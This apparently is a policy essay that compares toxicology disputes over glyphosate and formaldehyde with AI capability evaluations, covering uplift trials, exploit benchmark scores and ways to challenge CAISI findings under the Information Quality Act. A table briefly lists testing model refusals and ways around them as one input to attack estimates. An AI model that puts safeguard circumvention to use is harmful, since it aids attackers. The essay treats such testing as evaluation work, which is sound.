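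Judging risk from evidence of a hazard depends heavily on assumptions about exposure. In a large 2025 study of rodents, cancers appeared mostly at a glyphosate dose of 50 mg per kilogram of body weight per day, which is 3,750 mg a day for a 75 kg adult. If food contained the most glyphosate that US law allows (0.1 mg per kilogram for rice and 0.5 mg for okra), that adult would have to eat 37.5 tonnes of rice or 7.5 tonnes of okra a day to reach this dose. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, by the science blogger Health Nerd (2026), estimated the amounts at about 37.5 kg and 7.5 kg, which is a thousand times too low.

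The choice of food matters too. The limit for wheat is 30 mg per kilogram, which brings the amount down to 125 kg. Regulators also commonly divide by 100, because people may be more sensitive than rats and some people are more sensitive than others. That leaves 1.25 kg of wheat a day, which is a large amount but not an absurd one. *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol* (Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues, 2026) reports that actual residues are generally below the legal limits. The same rodent study therefore gives answers ranging from tonnes to little more than a kilogram, depending on how the calculation is done.

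### Why two agencies disagreed about glyphosate

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found sufficient evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in animals and limited evidence in people, from studies linking it to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer in humans. The European Chemicals Agency found that the evidence did not meet the European Union's criteria for classifying it as a carcinogen.

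The agencies were partly answering different questions. IARC ranks the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer under some conditions, without estimating how many people will get it. The EPA must decide whether a product is safe when used as its label directs. This difference only partly explains their disagreement, because the EPA's phrase "not likely to be carcinogenic" is also a statement about hazard.

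In assessing glyphosate, IARC relied on public research, while the EPA also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted to get their products approved. The EPA counted 15 animal studies to IARC's eight. The larger set makes the EPA less likely to have missed unpublished negative results, but it is harder for outsiders to check, as a private benchmark is. IARC also gave more weight to evidence on farm workers and commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients. As Quraishi and colleagues noted, some of these ingredients may help glyphosate pass through the skin, so a finding about the pure chemical may not hold for the product.

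One fault in the EPA's reasoning was independent of its choice of studies. In a 2020 interim decision, the agency used its "not likely" label even though it could not reach a conclusion about non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *NRDC v. USEPA* (2022) that these positions were inconsistent. It vacated the human-health part of the decision and told the agency to provide further analysis and explanation. The EPA later withdrew the interim decision.

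The court found that an agency has not shown a substance is unlikely to cause cancer if it can't tell whether the substance causes one particular kind. It did not find that glyphosate causes cancer. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake as the agency if it tested 20 volunteers, found no clear difference between those who had a model's help and those who didn't, and reported that the model gives no uplift.

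The EPA is still working on a replacement. In December 2025 it expected to publish a new assessment for comment during 2026, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). By September 2026 it expected to publish in early 2027 and had agreed with the health department to expand the information it would consider, according to Neeley's *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (2026).

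### A review with hidden authors

In 2000 a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* concluded that Roundup, the best-known glyphosate weedkiller, posed no health risk to humans. Its named authors were Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Roundup's maker, Monsanto. In 2017 a lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, an employee proposed that the company write a new paper and that outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak", and said the company had handled the 2000 review that way.

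The journal retracted the review in November 2025. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the journal's co-editor, Martin van den Berg, said nobody had complained to him until two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, wrote in July 2025. The editors then took a month to investigate. Researchers had cited the review 614 times, many presumably without having heard of the emails. An agency that relies on an outside paper or benchmark should therefore keep checking that it is sound, because the people who discover a fault may never contact the agency.

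According to the retraction notice, which Nestle (2026) quotes, the authors may have received undisclosed payment from Monsanto, and it was unclear which parts the company's employees had written. Van den Berg also criticised the authors for relying on Monsanto's unpublished studies when others existed. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the acknowledgements had thanked the company's scientists for their contributions. This defence is weak because readers who see thanks for "scientific support" will not conclude that the company wrote the paper.

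In July 2026, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues) called for the journal to reverse the retraction. The retraction is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer, and most of van den Berg's concerns were about authorship. But the people who write a review decide which studies deserve attention and how much to trust them. Readers cannot reproduce that judgement as they could a calculation, so they need to know who made it. The same applies to an AI evaluator's choice of benchmarks.

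Without a lawsuit, the emails about the 2000 review might never have become public, and such discoveries may become rarer. *Monsanto SCOTUS Win Ignites MAHA Revolt Over Glyphosate* (Parker, 2026) reported that the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto in June 2026. The ruling made it harder for people with cancer to hold pesticide makers liable.

### Formaldehyde and the case for systematic review

Formaldehyde is a gas that manufacturers use in glues and wood panels. In 2010 the EPA released a draft assessment that linked breathing it to cancers of the nose and throat and to leukaemia. The National Research Council reviewed the draft in 2011 and found that the EPA had not adequately explained how it selected studies, judged their quality or weighed them against one another.

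The council accepted that formaldehyde can cause cancer in the upper throat. It was not persuaded by the EPA's reasoning about leukaemia, which starts in the bone marrow, because formaldehyde reacts with tissue where it enters the body and is unlikely to reach the marrow intact. The council objected that readers couldn't tell how the agency had got from a long list of studies to its answer, but it did not conclude that the EPA was wrong.

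The council's advice helped move the EPA towards systematic review, in which reviewers decide how they will find and judge studies before they weigh the results. The plan by Quraishi and colleagues, who work at or with the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), shows how this works for glyphosate and cancers of the blood and lymph system:

1. Define the people, exposure, comparison group and outcome that a study must cover.
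2. Search three databases with published search terms, in any language.
3. Screen the results. The team found 36 relevant papers and excluded five, for instance because they gave no estimate for glyphosate itself.
4. Rate each study for bias, including how it chose participants, measured their exposure and dealt with other causes of cancer.
5. Combine the evidence and ask whether chance, bias or another cause could explain it.

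The screening also showed how little independent evidence there was. Eight of the remaining 31 papers followed groups of people over time, but they came from only two study populations, which partly overlapped. Six of the eight used the same study of American farmers and other pesticide users. Someone who counted papers would have counted many of the same people several times. Exposure is also difficult to measure. Half the glyphosate in a person's urine is gone in less than ten hours, so a urine test shows almost nothing about what a farmer sprayed 20 years ago.

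In August 2024 the EPA finished its formaldehyde assessment, concluding that breathing formaldehyde can cause cancers of the nose and upper throat, as well as myeloid leukaemia. The agency had reached much the same answer as it had 14 years earlier, but critics could now see each step and say where they disagreed.

In December 2025 the EPA signalled that it would look at formaldehyde again under the main US law on toxic chemicals (Campbell 2025, *TSCA*). This time the main question was the dose-response relationship. In its 2024 assessment, the EPA had assumed that cancer risk falls in a straight line towards zero as exposure falls. In the new draft, it assumed a threshold, so that a concentration too low to irritate people's eyes and airways would also be too low to cause cancer.

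In an invented example, the straight-line method gives an extra lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 for each microgram of formaldehyde in a cubic metre of air, so the extra risk at ten micrograms is 1 in 10,000. If there is instead a threshold at 100 micrograms, the extra risk at ten is zero. A study of a few hundred rats could not distinguish between these answers directly, because it would be very unlikely to include even one extra tumour. Even with a systematic review, which makes the choice between them easier to see, scientists still have to choose using evidence about how the cancer develops.

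### The same reviews, read in opposite ways

The NIEHS team posted its glyphosate reviews in November 2026. In *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, contrasted them sharply with the EPA's position. It pointed out that the NIEHS and the EPA had drawn on the same research and differed mainly in the protocols they used to assess it. But Health Nerd thought the reviews largely agreed with the EPA, because the two best human studies found no association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

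Each reading goes further than the reviews do. The human review found a positive association overall but warned that chance "cannot be reasonably ruled out". According to the summary, glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but the effects were generally small and other studies did not always replicate them. An outside panel examined the EPA's glyphosate paper in December 2016, contrary to the campaign group's claim that scientists outside the agency never review its cancer findings. Some panel members objected that the EPA had not followed its own guidelines.

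The NIEHS originally planned to finish by assigning the evidence to a formal category, but dropped that step when it decided to publish the work as journal articles. It disclosed the change in a note at the front of the protocol, which is good practice. But without a final category, advocates were free to supply their own. If an AI evaluator publishes only scores, politicians will likewise supply their own categories.

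### What an uplift study adds

A benchmark score resembles a hazard finding, because it shows what a model can do under test conditions. The token budget is a little like a dose, because a model can solve more tasks with a larger budget. Whether anyone is harmed depends on who can get the model, whether its safeguards stop them, how skilled they are and how well their targets defend themselves.

Uplift studies, the subject of NIST's November draft (Special Publication 2400-801), measure one part of the risk, which is how much a model adds to what people can already do. Researchers usually give the model to volunteers chosen at random, because people who choose to use one may already be more skilled or determined than those who don't.

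Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, adapted four standard kinds of validity to these studies. In a trial of whether a model helps computing students write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw, they would raise these questions:

- **Statistical conclusion validity:** did enough students take part to separate a real difference from luck?
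- **Internal validity:** did the model cause the difference, or did some of the comparison group secretly use a chatbot?
- **Construct validity:** does the task measure the ability that worries officials? Exploiting a flaw that the researchers point out is easier than finding a new one.
- **External validity:** would the result hold for other people, other software and other models?

The guidelines add a fifth principle, which covers transparency, repeatability and verification.

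The number of volunteers is often the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose 20% of students succeed without the model and 30% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

Few laboratories could train and supervise 580 novices in a biology experiment. A smaller trial can detect a large effect, but if it finds no effect, the researchers should report the largest uplift that their data can't rule out.

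The comparison group determines what the result means. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Some used Anthropic's Fable 5 and others used Anthropic's older model, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Readers could easily mistake this for the speed-up over working without AI, which would be about 3.6 times if Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed. A government deciding whether to release a new model needs a comparison with models people already have, but to learn how dangerous AI has become overall, it needs a comparison with people working without AI.

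Transcripts of participants' exchanges with a model can explain a result that a simple average leaves unclear. A 2025 laboratory trial found that language models did not uplift novices in biology. One possible reason was that laboratory work requires practical skill that nobody can learn from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the trial's transcripts and found that the models had also frequently given wrong advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use. A 2026 model recommended the right fragments. The trial may well have been correct about the models it tested, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about current ones.

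### From an exploit score to a policy

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test built on known Chrome bugs. To conclude from this that the United States should restrict Kimi K3 because it will cause more successful cyberattacks, an official would need to make several further assumptions. The values in this table are invented.

| Assumption | Value | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
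| People who would attempt an attack | 1,000 | Crime and intelligence reports |
| Share who can obtain, run and direct the model | 40% | Hardware costs and studies of users |
| Share of those whom the safeguards fail to stop | 100% | Tests of refusals and ways around them |
| Chance of a working exploit with Kimi K3 | 30% | An uplift study |
| Chance with the best alternative | 20% | The study's comparison group |
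| Share of exploits that get past the target's defences | 25% | Records of updates and detected attacks |

The number of extra successful attacks is:

1,000 × 0.4 × 1 × (0.30 − 0.20) × 0.25 = 10

Someone who applied the 32% score to all 1,000 people would have predicted 320. Even the 30% in the table doesn't follow from the score. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so a model can score 32% without producing a working exploit for 32% of the bugs. Developers have also already fixed those bugs, and someone with little skill may not get as much out of the model as a professional evaluator did.

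Defenders can also use the model. If it helps them find and fix flaws, the share of exploits that succeed might fall from 25% to 15%. There would then be 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.30 × 0.15 = 18 successful attacks with Kimi K3 available and 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 20 without it. Releasing the model would slightly reduce the number of successful attacks, even though its benchmark score had not changed.

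The official also has to show that the restriction would work. Kimi K3's weights are already public, so a ban on American companies hosting it would do little to stop a criminal who has a copy. If the ban stopped one attacker in ten, it would prevent one of the ten extra attacks in the original calculation. Whether that justifies the burden on legitimate users depends on how much damage an attack does and on a judgement about fairness and freedom, which the official cannot get from a test.

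CAISI doesn't have to answer all of these questions before it publishes a score. NIST itself lists how to interpret and act on benchmark results among the open questions. But CAISI should name the steps from test result to risk that its evidence does not cover. For Kimi K3, it could say in one sentence that the institutes tested the model's ability to attack known flaws and did not estimate how many attacks would succeed.

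### Where the comparison with toxicology breaks down

A chemical stays the same while scientists debate its risks. Glyphosate is the same molecule that American regulators first approved in the 1970s, so a study from 2005 is still relevant. Evaluations of AI models can go out of date much faster. About two months after its July report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI published an evaluation of the model's successor. A better scaffold can also suddenly make an old model more dangerous.

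Wani (2026), in *AI RCTs Are Booming—To Be Useful, They Must Evolve*, points to another difficulty for randomised trials. More and more people already use AI, so it is becoming hard to find a comparison group that doesn't use it, or to stop the group's members from using it at home.

Toxicologists also have standard tests. Under international guidelines that go back to 1981, a cancer study in rodents normally lasts about two years and uses three doses, with at least 50 animals of each sex at each dose, plus an untreated group. Regulators in different countries can then accept the same study. For AI, CAISI wrote in January 2026 that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes some early solutions drawn from interviews with 16 practitioners, including shared libraries of tasks and evaluation software with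 recorded versions. These would make uplift studies easier to compare, but the glyphosate dispute shows that standard tests do not guarantee agreement about what the results mean.

AI evaluators can test the model itself, while toxicologists must often infer what a chemical does to people from what it does to rats. AI evaluators can also repeat most tests within days. A good use of that speed would be to study how uplift changes with benchmark scores, much as toxicologists study how tumour rates change with dose. Researchers could run the same uplift study with several models that have different scores and measure how much uplift rises with score. Officials could then use a new model's benchmark score to make a rough estimate of its uplift while a proper trial was under way. The estimate would need a wide margin of error, especially for a model that scored higher than any in the original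 study.

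## Asking an agency to correct a finding

Reviewers can all miss an error, and officials may already be quoting the result by the time someone notices it. The Information Quality Act lets people formally ask a federal agency to correct what it has published. NIST's handling of a recent request about a benchmark figure in cryptography gives a good idea of what someone challenging an AI evaluation could expect.

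### The procedure at NIST

Under NIST's guidelines, an affected person is anyone who uses, benefits from or is harmed by the information. Individuals, companies, associations and state governments all count. An American company that hosts V4 Pro could probably challenge CAISI's evaluation of the model, and so could DeepSeek, since the guidelines don't mention nationality.

A request must be in writing and include:

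- the requester's name and contact details
- a statement that the request is made under section 515, the part of the 2000 spending law that contains the act
- a precise description of the information, including when and where the requester obtained it
- an explanation of how the requester is affected
- the ways in which the information breaks the guidelines, and why the requester thinks it is wrong

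The requester has the burden of proof. It is heavier if the information has passed formal, independent, external peer review, because NIST then presumes it is objective. CAISI has not announced such a review for the V4 Pro evaluation. NIST can reject a request if a correction would serve no useful purpose, for instance because the information was valid only briefly. It makes an exception for errors that keep recurring.

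The request goes to the chief of the division that published the information. The chief first considers whether the requester's assertions, if true, would amount to a breach of the guidelines. If so, the chief investigates and decides the request without a hearing. The chief probably understands the work better than anyone else at NIST, but also has the most reason to defend it.

NIST aims to answer a correction request within 60 days and can't take more than 120 unless the requester agrees. The answer must respond to each argument about data quality and leave out opinions on policy. In 2019 NIST committed to showing OMB a draft of each answer before sending it.

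The requester then has 30 days to appeal to NIST's Associate Director for Laboratory Programs. Nobody who worked on the first answer may work on the appeal. NIST usually decides appeals within 60 days, but its guidelines set no upper limit. The head of NIST is currently also CAISI's acting director. If the acting director decided a request in place of a division chief, the associate director would have to overrule the head of the agency to grant the appeal.

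OMB told agencies in 2004 to post every correction request, response and appeal online, but it set no deadline. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Information Quality Act* (2015) that three of nine agencies had not posted requests a year or more after the fiscal year ended. In August 2026, NIST's public list had entries only for 2025. No request to correct an AI evaluation is publicly known, but one could exist without appearing on a list.

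### A disputed benchmark figure

In March 2025 NIST published a report on four candidate methods for encrypting data so that future quantum computers can't read it. One table listed a version of the candidate Classic McEliece as needing about 114 million processor cycles to create a key, but the designers' documentation listed 36 million.

Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer at the University of Illinois Chicago and one of the designers, first complained on NIST's public mailing list. NIST replied on 1 May that the table accurately reflected the benchmarks it had cited. Six days later Bernstein filed a formal request, *Section 515 of Public Law 106-554* (Bernstein, 2025). He argued that NIST had used measurements of software from 2019, left out the source website's warning that its figures were out of date, and given no margin of error.

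NIST (2025) denied the request after 89 days. It classed the report as "fundamental research communication", which its guidelines do not cover. It still answered the arguments, saying that it had copied the figure correctly from a project called Open Quantum Safe, that it was confident the figure described the current version, and that a better figure would not have changed its decision to choose another candidate, HQC.

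The denial led Bernstein to look again, and he found that he had been wrong about the cause. He withdrew his claim about the 2019 software in the mailing-list discussion *Classic McEliece* (Bernstein, 2025). Open Quantum Safe had measured its own version of the program, which used a much slower sorting method. His *Appeal under Section 515 of Public Law 106-554* (Bernstein, 2025) included commands that anyone could run to check this. On his computer, the Open Quantum Safe version took about 126 million cycles, compared with about 40 million after he restored the original sorting method.

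NIST rejected the appeal on 22 January 2026. New reviewers had examined it, but they relied on the same exclusion for research and said it would be inappropriate to replace one of 48 figures with a figure from another source. The appeal alone took 166 days, 43 of them because of a government shutdown. Even without the shutdown, it took twice the usual time.

Bernstein had the better argument about the figure. NIST described it as a measurement of the program that the designers had submitted, and copying the number correctly did not make that description correct. His appeal also identified a copying mistake elsewhere in the report, where NIST listed a rival method's operations per second as thousands of cycles. But he went too far in accusing NIST of falsifying data, because a careless mistake explains the evidence just as well.

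NIST was probably right that the correction would not have changed its choice. Even the designers' figure for creating a Classic McEliece key was more than 300 times HQC's, which was about 105,000 cycles. That is a good reason to keep the decision, but it doesn't justify leaving a wrong figure in place when others may use it for other decisions.

The exclusion for research could matter even more for AI evaluations. NIST applied it to a report that explained an official decision and had passed an internal review board. If NIST treated CAISI's reports the same way, nobody would have a right under the act to have them corrected, however serious the error.

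### Two early petitions

Industry groups started using the act almost as soon as the procedures took effect in October 2002. That November, the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, an industry-backed group, and two organisations representing growers petitioned the EPA about atrazine, a weedkiller widely used on maize. The agency's assessment of atrazine's environmental risks cited experiments in which the chemical disrupted frogs' hormones. The petitioners argued that no validated tests existed for such effects, so the results could not meet the standard of reliable and reproducible science.

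The EPA dealt with the argument in its wider review of atrazine. In 2003 it let farmers keep using the chemical and said hormone disruption was not yet a legitimate basis for regulation because the agency had no accepted test for it. Critics saw this as proof that the act could block protective regulation. The petition may not have decided the outcome, because a scientific panel that advised the EPA that year also thought the frog studies were too weak to confirm or rule out an effect.

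If agencies accepted the petitioners' argument in full, a developer could use it against almost any unwelcome finding, because hardly any test of an AI model has official validation. The argument also demands more than the reproducibility standard in the White House guidelines, because an outsider can reproduce the analysis of a test that no authority has approved.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute used the act to challenge the National Assessment, a government-sponsored report from 2000 on how climate change might affect the United States. In February 2003, the institute petitioned the White House science office to stop distributing the report, arguing that the report's two climate models had reproduced past American temperatures no better than random numbers would. The institute sued that August and dropped the case in November, after the government added a disclaimer to the report's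 website.

The disclaimer stated that the assessment had not gone through the science office's information-quality guidelines. This was true but not very informative, since the assessment was about two years older than the guidelines. Nobody had ruled on the models. A similar disclaimer on a CAISI evaluation would let critics suggest that the government had disowned the result, without helping readers judge whether it was right.

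### How many requests succeed

The reported number of correction requests depends on what an agency counts as a request. Agencies reported more than 24,000 in the 2003 fiscal year, nearly all of them revisions to flood insurance maps. The total fell to 62 in 2004, after the agencies stopped counting these routine changes. OMB and the campaign group OMB Watch also disagreed about the 2003 total, with OMB counting 35 requests and OMB Watch at least 98, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog group questions report on information quality* (2004).

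The best counts leave out the routine changes. Two of them cover 2003 and 2004: OMB's own, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *The Information Quality Act*, and one in GAO's *Information Quality Act* (2006). GAO's 2015 report covers a later period.

| Fiscal years | Source | Requests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | Congressional Research Service | 85 | Agencies first denied 45. Requesters appealed 28 of these, and agencies had denied 13 appeals by the end of 2004 |
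| 2003–04 | GAO | 80 | Requesters appealed 39 decisions, and eight appeals led to changes |
| 2010–14 | GAO | 87 | Agencies did not make the requested correction in 59 cases |

In the later period, therefore, at most 28 of 87 requests (32%) produced the correction the requester wanted. In 15 of the other 59, the agency had dealt with the matter through a different process, such as public comments on a proposed rule. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, posted only eight requests in those five years. Its officials told GAO that most of its research was relatively uncontroversial, but CAISI's rankings have been controversial.

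More recent figures are less complete. According to OMB's *Information Quality Act Reporting Code and Analysis Repository*, the office did not collect data every year between 2019 and 2022, and in 2023 it asked agencies to supply the missing data in less detail than before.

### Does the process obstruct agencies?

Critics say that companies use correction requests to manufacture doubt. A company can delay a rule or make officials more cautious by raising enough questions about the evidence, even if it never proves that its product is safe. The law professor Sidney Shapiro told Congress that regulated companies and their trade associations had filed 72% of requests, and he accused them of using the act to discredit evidence that they had failed to keep out of court (Shapiro 2005).

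Supporters reply that agencies publish more carefully if they know someone can challenge them. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness (2004), one of the atrazine petitioners, quoted OMB's finding that "virtually all segments of society" had used the act. Environmental groups do use the act. PEER, which criticised the Gold Standard Science order, asked a Commerce Department agency to correct information about Alaskan red king crab. *Information Quality Act/PFAS* (Wright, 2025) describes PEER's request to the EPA about long-lasting industrial chemicals.

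The counts support part of each argument. GAO found that businesses and other profit-oriented groups filed more than half of the requests in 2003 and 2004, though less than Shapiro's figure. For 2010 to 2014, GAO counted 13 requests from businesses and 50 from a category that combined trade associations with advocacy groups, so industry's share could have been anywhere from about 15% to 72%.

The 30 agencies in GAO's study together received an average of 17 requests a year, so it is unlikely that requests paralysed the government in those years. But even a few requests can do harm if they concern important rules. GAO pointed out that a request filed before an agency proposes a rule could affect when, or whether, the agency acts. Counting requests does not measure that effect, and neither OMB nor the agencies tracked the act's costs or effects.

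There is also little evidence that the act makes agencies more careful. Eight of 39 appeals succeeded, so some officials did change their minds when a requester persisted. The threat of a challenge may also prevent errors, which would not appear in these counts. But agencies have little reason to fear a challenge, because they judge it themselves and usually rule in their own favor.

Delay affects requesters too. PEER (2022) waited more than a year and a half before the agency rejected its request about the king crab. The 120-day limit has not ended such delays. White Coat Waste, a group that campaigns against animal experiments, sent a request to the National Institutes of Health on 29 January 2026. Exactly 120 days later, NIH (2026) replied that it was still reviewing the request and expected to answer by 28 July.

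A challenge to an AI evaluation would most likely come from a developer with money at stake. That is a reason to publish the request and the developer's financial interest in it, but the developer may also be the only outsider who knows that a setting was wrong.

### A request about DeepSeek's eight-month lag

Suppose an American company that hosts DeepSeek V4 Pro loses customers because of CAISI's finding that the model was about eight months behind, and asks NIST for a correction. NIST might first reply that the evaluation is research and outside the guidelines, as it told Bernstein. The company would have a better answer than Bernstein, who was challenging a report in a numbered research series, because CAISI published the V4 Pro evaluation as a web page, a format that NIST's guidelines expressly cover.

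The company could then raise at least five grounds.

| Ground | NIST's likely answer | Strength of the ground |
|---|---|---|
| The lag has no margin of error | CAISI wrote "about" and gave margins for the ability scores | Strong, because NIST's own policy on uncertainty supports it |
| ARC-AGI-2 had a fifth of the weight | CAISI disclosed the weights, and experts can reasonably prefer others | Weak, unless other reasonable weights change the lag |
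| Outsiders can't recompute the scores | Only influential information must be reproducible, and NIST produces none | Strong if the company can prove that the finding was influential |
| DeepSeek's hacking score of 32% is partly an estimate | A note under the table discloses this | Moderate, because CAISI did not say how many challenges the model attempted |
| One figure for the lag hides DeepSeek's good results in mathematics | The page gives separate scores for mathematics | Weak, because readers can see those scores |

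NIST might not answer the company's strongest argument. Bernstein cited the same policy on uncertainty, but NIST summarised his request as four claims in its denial and left that argument out. The company should therefore number its arguments and cite any omission as a ground for appeal.

To prove influence, the company could submit messages from customers who cited the evaluation when they cancelled. The argument about weights is harder to prove, because the company would need task results that CAISI has not published. The company could instead ask CAISI to recalculate the lag without ARC-AGI-2 and publish both figures.

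The company should ask for small, specific changes, such as a range for the lag and the number of hacking challenges DeepSeek attempted. NIST could make both without withdrawing its conclusion. Even so, NIST would most likely deny the request, perhaps with a clarification. In the period GAO studied, agencies turned down about two-thirds of requests, and NIST refused Bernstein's even though he had supplied commands for checking his claim.

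### When the answer comes too late

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. Four weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. If someone had requested a correction on the day CAISI published, the 120-day limit would have expired on 14 November, three months after GLM-5.3 came out. If the request took as long as Bernstein's case, the final decision would come on 3 April 2027.

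By then few buyers would care about GLM-5.2's exact score, and NIST could argue that a correction no longer served a useful purpose. The requester's best reply would be to cite the exception for recurring errors. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 use the same base model, so a mistake in how CAISI ran one could easily affect its results for the other. CAISI also uses old scores as reference points for new models, so an uncorrected error can keep affecting comparisons after buyers lose interest in the original model.

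A shorter legal deadline would help, but an agency that had only two weeks to answer a complicated statistical objection might deny it without considering it carefully. Agencies need a separate, faster process for correcting simple mistakes.

### A comment window

CAISI could invite comments from anyone for two weeks after it publishes an evaluation. It could promise to answer reports of factual errors, such as a wrong model version or a faulty check, within five working days, and disputes about methods within a month. This would add to the short comment period for developers before publication by letting buyers and independent researchers respond, since they see the results only afterwards.

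NIST's cryptography mailing list shows that public discussion can be useful. Bernstein received a reply to his April message within a week, while the reply to his formal request took 89 days. Other specialists joined the discussion, and one thought that the disputed figure was probably wrong but doubted that it mattered much, because Classic McEliece users tend to create keys rarely. Bernstein could also correct his own mistake where the list's readers had seen it.

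But NIST quickly defended the figure on the list, and months of discussion did not change its position. It did promptly fix a different error in the same report, a figure of 4,246 that should have been 446. Informal comments seem to work well for undisputed typing errors, but for anything else the agency needs a reason to take an objection seriously.

### Dated version histories

A version history lists each change to a published document. CAISI's pages have only part of one. The V4 Pro page is marked "Released May 1, Updated May 2, 2026" but doesn't explain what changed, and neither does the UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3. CAISI may have fixed a spelling mistake or altered a score, so someone who quoted the first version can't tell whether the quotation is still right.

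A useful entry would give the date, the old and new text, the reason for the change, and any effect on the conclusions. In the earlier example of faulty checks, it might read, "Model A's score changed from 58% to 70%, because the checks had rejected 24 correct repairs. Model A now ranks above model B." CAISI should keep the old version online and notify any officials it knows have used the result. None of this requires a new law or much money, and most software developers already keep such records for their code.

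### A public error log

A version history records only the corrections an agency accepts. It would omit Bernstein's complaint, because NIST never changed the figure. A public error log would also list objections that CAISI had rejected or not yet answered. Each entry would give the objection's date, the evidence, any reply from CAISI and any financial interest of the person who raised it. CAISI could then link to the entry in a short note beside the disputed figure.

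The log is the design most open to abuse. A developer could submit dozens of weak objections and then announce that its poor score was "under dispute". To discourage this, CAISI should accept only objections that identify a particular figure or statement and give evidence against it. It should group duplicates and add a note to the evaluation only if an objection could change a conclusion.

Someone outside CAISI should decide which objections meet that test, because otherwise CAISI could keep the most damaging ones from its readers. The outside review editor who followed the evaluation before publication would be a good choice, since that editor would already know the methods and could decide within days. Anyone who wanted a complete answer and an appeal could still file a formal request.

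## Challenging an evaluation in court

A company that loses its appeal at NIST can consider suing, most likely under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. This law lets courts set aside an agency's decision that is illegal, "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency ignored important evidence or can't explain its reasoning. But before a judge considers any benchmark score, the company has to prove that the evaluation harmed it, identify a legal right that the agency violated, and show that the evaluation was a final decision with legal consequences. In the leading cases about other agencies' information, most challengers failed to meet at least one of these requirements.

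### Proving harm

A federal court will hear a case only from someone with standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant probably caused and the court could probably remedy. A company that loses sales because of an official finding can often meet this test.

In *Tozzi v. U.S. Department of Health & Human Services* (2001), Brevet Industries, which made plastic connectors for heart surgery, challenged the department's decision to upgrade dioxin from a suspected to a known human carcinogen. Burning PVC plastic releases dioxin, and over 95% of Brevet's sales depended on hospitals continuing to use PVC. The department argued that environmental groups would have pressed hospitals to abandon PVC anyway. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies, held that the upgrade only had to be a "substantial factor" in customers'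 decisions. It noted that three California cities had already cited an earlier stage of the government's review in resolutions against PVC.

An American company that hosts DeepSeek V4 Pro could make the same argument if customers had cited the eight-month lag CAISI reported when they left. The company might need more evidence than Brevet did, because the court thought the word "carcinogen" made economic harm much more likely.

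### A right to correct information

A company that loses money because of an evaluation can challenge it in court only if the agency also broke a law that the company can enforce. Courts have repeatedly refused to enforce the Information Quality Act for private challengers, even though it looks like the obvious law to use.

In 2003 the Salt Institute, a trade association, and the US Chamber of Commerce petitioned a federal health institute over its public statements that eating less salt would lower everyone's blood pressure. They believed this was true only of some people, and asked for the raw data from two studies that the institute had partly funded. The institute refused, and they sued. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), the Fourth Circuit held that the Information Quality Act "creates no legal rights in any third parties" and only orders OMB to write guidelines. The two organizations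 claimed injury only from the missing data and the allegedly incorrect statements. Because the act gave them no right to the data or to correct information, they had no injury and therefore no standing.

The court contrasted the Information Quality Act with laws that grant a right to information, such as the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which the Environmental Defense Fund later used against the Climate Working Group. The D.C. Circuit also found no enforceable right under the Information Quality Act in *Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), a dispute over which areas met national air-quality standards.

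Two other appeals courts based their decisions on what the guidelines exclude. In the D.C. Circuit's *Prime Time International Company v. Vilsack* (2010), a maker of small cigars objected to the fees it had to pay into a fund for tobacco farmers. The Department of Agriculture had put the company's market share at between 4.81% and 7.78%, while commercial sales data suggested 1.05% to 2.5%. Prime Time asked the department to disclose and correct its data under the Information Quality Act, but the department never replied. The court found that the department didn't have to reply, because the guidelines exclude adjudications involving specific parties.

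Prime Time failed to get the data corrected, but it did better under the law that had created the fees. The department believed this law required it to count every cigar equally, whatever its size. The court disagreed and sent the case back, which gave the company a good chance of changing the fees. The court also called the difference between the two sets of market shares "troubling".

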